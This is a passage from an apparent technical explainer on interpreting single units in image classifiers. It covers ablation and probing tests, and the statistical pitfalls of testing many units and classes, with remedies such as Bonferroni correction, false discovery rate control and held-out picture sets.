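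| Removed alone, mean | Loss | Little loss* | No loss | No loss | No loss | Small or large loss* |
| Removed with matching units | No matches to remove | Loss | No matches to remove | No matches to remove | No loss from the unit itself | Loss grows with the number removed |
| Probe on the unit | Good | Good | Chance | Chance | Good | Poor |
| Probe on the rest of the layer | Worse | Good | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually good | Good if many units share the code |
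| Tests may not separate it from | Copies, if different features always occur together | Detectors of features that always occur together | A unit for rare pictures | A unit that varies only on rare pictures | A unit whose loss later layers make up for | Many imperfect copies |

There are two exceptions in which removing either unit badly damages classification. In the first, the units are copies with large, opposite weights. In the second, the difference between the two units encodes the class. A probe on a single unit tells them apart, because it can predict the class in the first case but not in the second.

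Two units can match because they compute the same thing, or because they detect different things that always appear together. If every ski resort picture has both snow and a ski lift, a snow unit and a lift unit may look like copies in every test. Telling them apart requires pictures with snow or a lift but not both. Dead and constant units also need to be tested on a more varied set of pictures.

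Many imperfect copies and a distributed code are harder to separate because they differ only in degree. If 50 units each carry the class with their own noise, removing a few hardly matters, and a probe improves as it reads more of them. A researcher could call these units imperfect copies or parts of a distributed code. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.

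### One class with 50 test pictures

The ImageNet validation set that Zhou and colleagues used has 50 pictures per class, so one picture is worth 2 points of class accuracy. Suppose that removing an unimportant unit turns each picture from right to wrong with a probability of 2% and from wrong to right with the same probability. On average the class loses nothing, but the standard deviation is

√(50 × 0.04) = 1.41 pictures

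or 2.8 points. For a single unit, a loss of 10 points would be very unlikely. But a researcher who tests all 512 units of a layer and reports the largest loss has 512 chances to find one. If a loss has probability q for one unit, and the units are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^512.

| Loss on the class, at least | Chance for one unit | Expected number among 512 | Chance of at least one |
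|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pictures, 6 points | 3.7% | 19 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 pictures, 8 points | 0.82% | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 5 pictures, 10 points | 0.15% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 6 pictures, 12 points | 0.022% | 0.11 | 10.5% |
| 7 pictures, 14 points | 0.003% | 0.014 | 1.4% |

So even if none of the 512 units mattered, the largest loss would almost certainly be 8 points or more, and about half the time it would be at least 10. The real chances depend on how often labels change, which the researcher can count. The units' losses also aren't independent, because all the units are tested on the same pictures, and the labels of the few pictures closest to a boundary change most often.

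Searching over classes has the same effect. With 1,000 classes, removing a single unit that does nothing in particular would lower accuracy on its worst-hit class by 10 points or more in 77% of cases. The results for the scene classifier are much less likely to be due to chance, because that test had 200 pictures per class. A loss of 10 points is then 20 pictures, and under the same assumptions the probability of such a loss for one unit and one class is less than one in a billion. Chance would also produce gains as large as the losses, whereas Zhou and colleagues found losses of up to 50 points and only slight gains.

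One remedy is a stricter significance threshold. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that 60 tests without any real effect give three false positives on average at the usual threshold of 5%. Testing 512 units would give about 26. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.01%, so removing a unit would have to lower the class's accuracy by seven pictures, or 14 points, to pass. A milder approach controls the false discovery rate, which *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines as the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. This approach misses fewer real effects, so it suits a first search for candidates.

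Selectivity scores need a similar check. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) ranks units by how much information each has about a concept, turns the ranks into scores, and defines a unit's selectivity s as one concept's share of its total score over C concepts. If units and concepts were unrelated, the chance of a selectivity of at least s for a given concept would be

(1 − s)^(C − 1)

With ten classes and s = 0.5, this is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, so about one unit in 512 would seem to get half of its score from cats by chance. The test compares units only with one another, so it can't detect a class that all units encode equally well.

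The other remedy is to choose units on one set of pictures and test them on another. Suppose one of the 512 units shows a loss of 10 points on the first 50 pictures purely by chance. Its expected loss on 50 new pictures is zero, and the chance of another 10-point loss is 0.15%. Only one unit is now being tested, so a loss of three pictures, or 6 points, is enough to pass the 5% limit, compared with 14 points when all 512 are tested. If the unit really matters, the new pictures also give a fair estimate of the loss, which the first set probably exaggerates.

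Splitting 50 pictures into two sets of 25 would make each picture account for 4 percentage points of accuracy. Bau and colleagues avoided this by ranking units on the training pictures. But a network that labels almost all of its training pictures correctly by wide margins will make few new errors when it loses a unit, which makes it hard to rank units by errors. Ranking them by how much their removal narrows the margin avoids this problem, because the margin can shrink on every picture even when no label changes.
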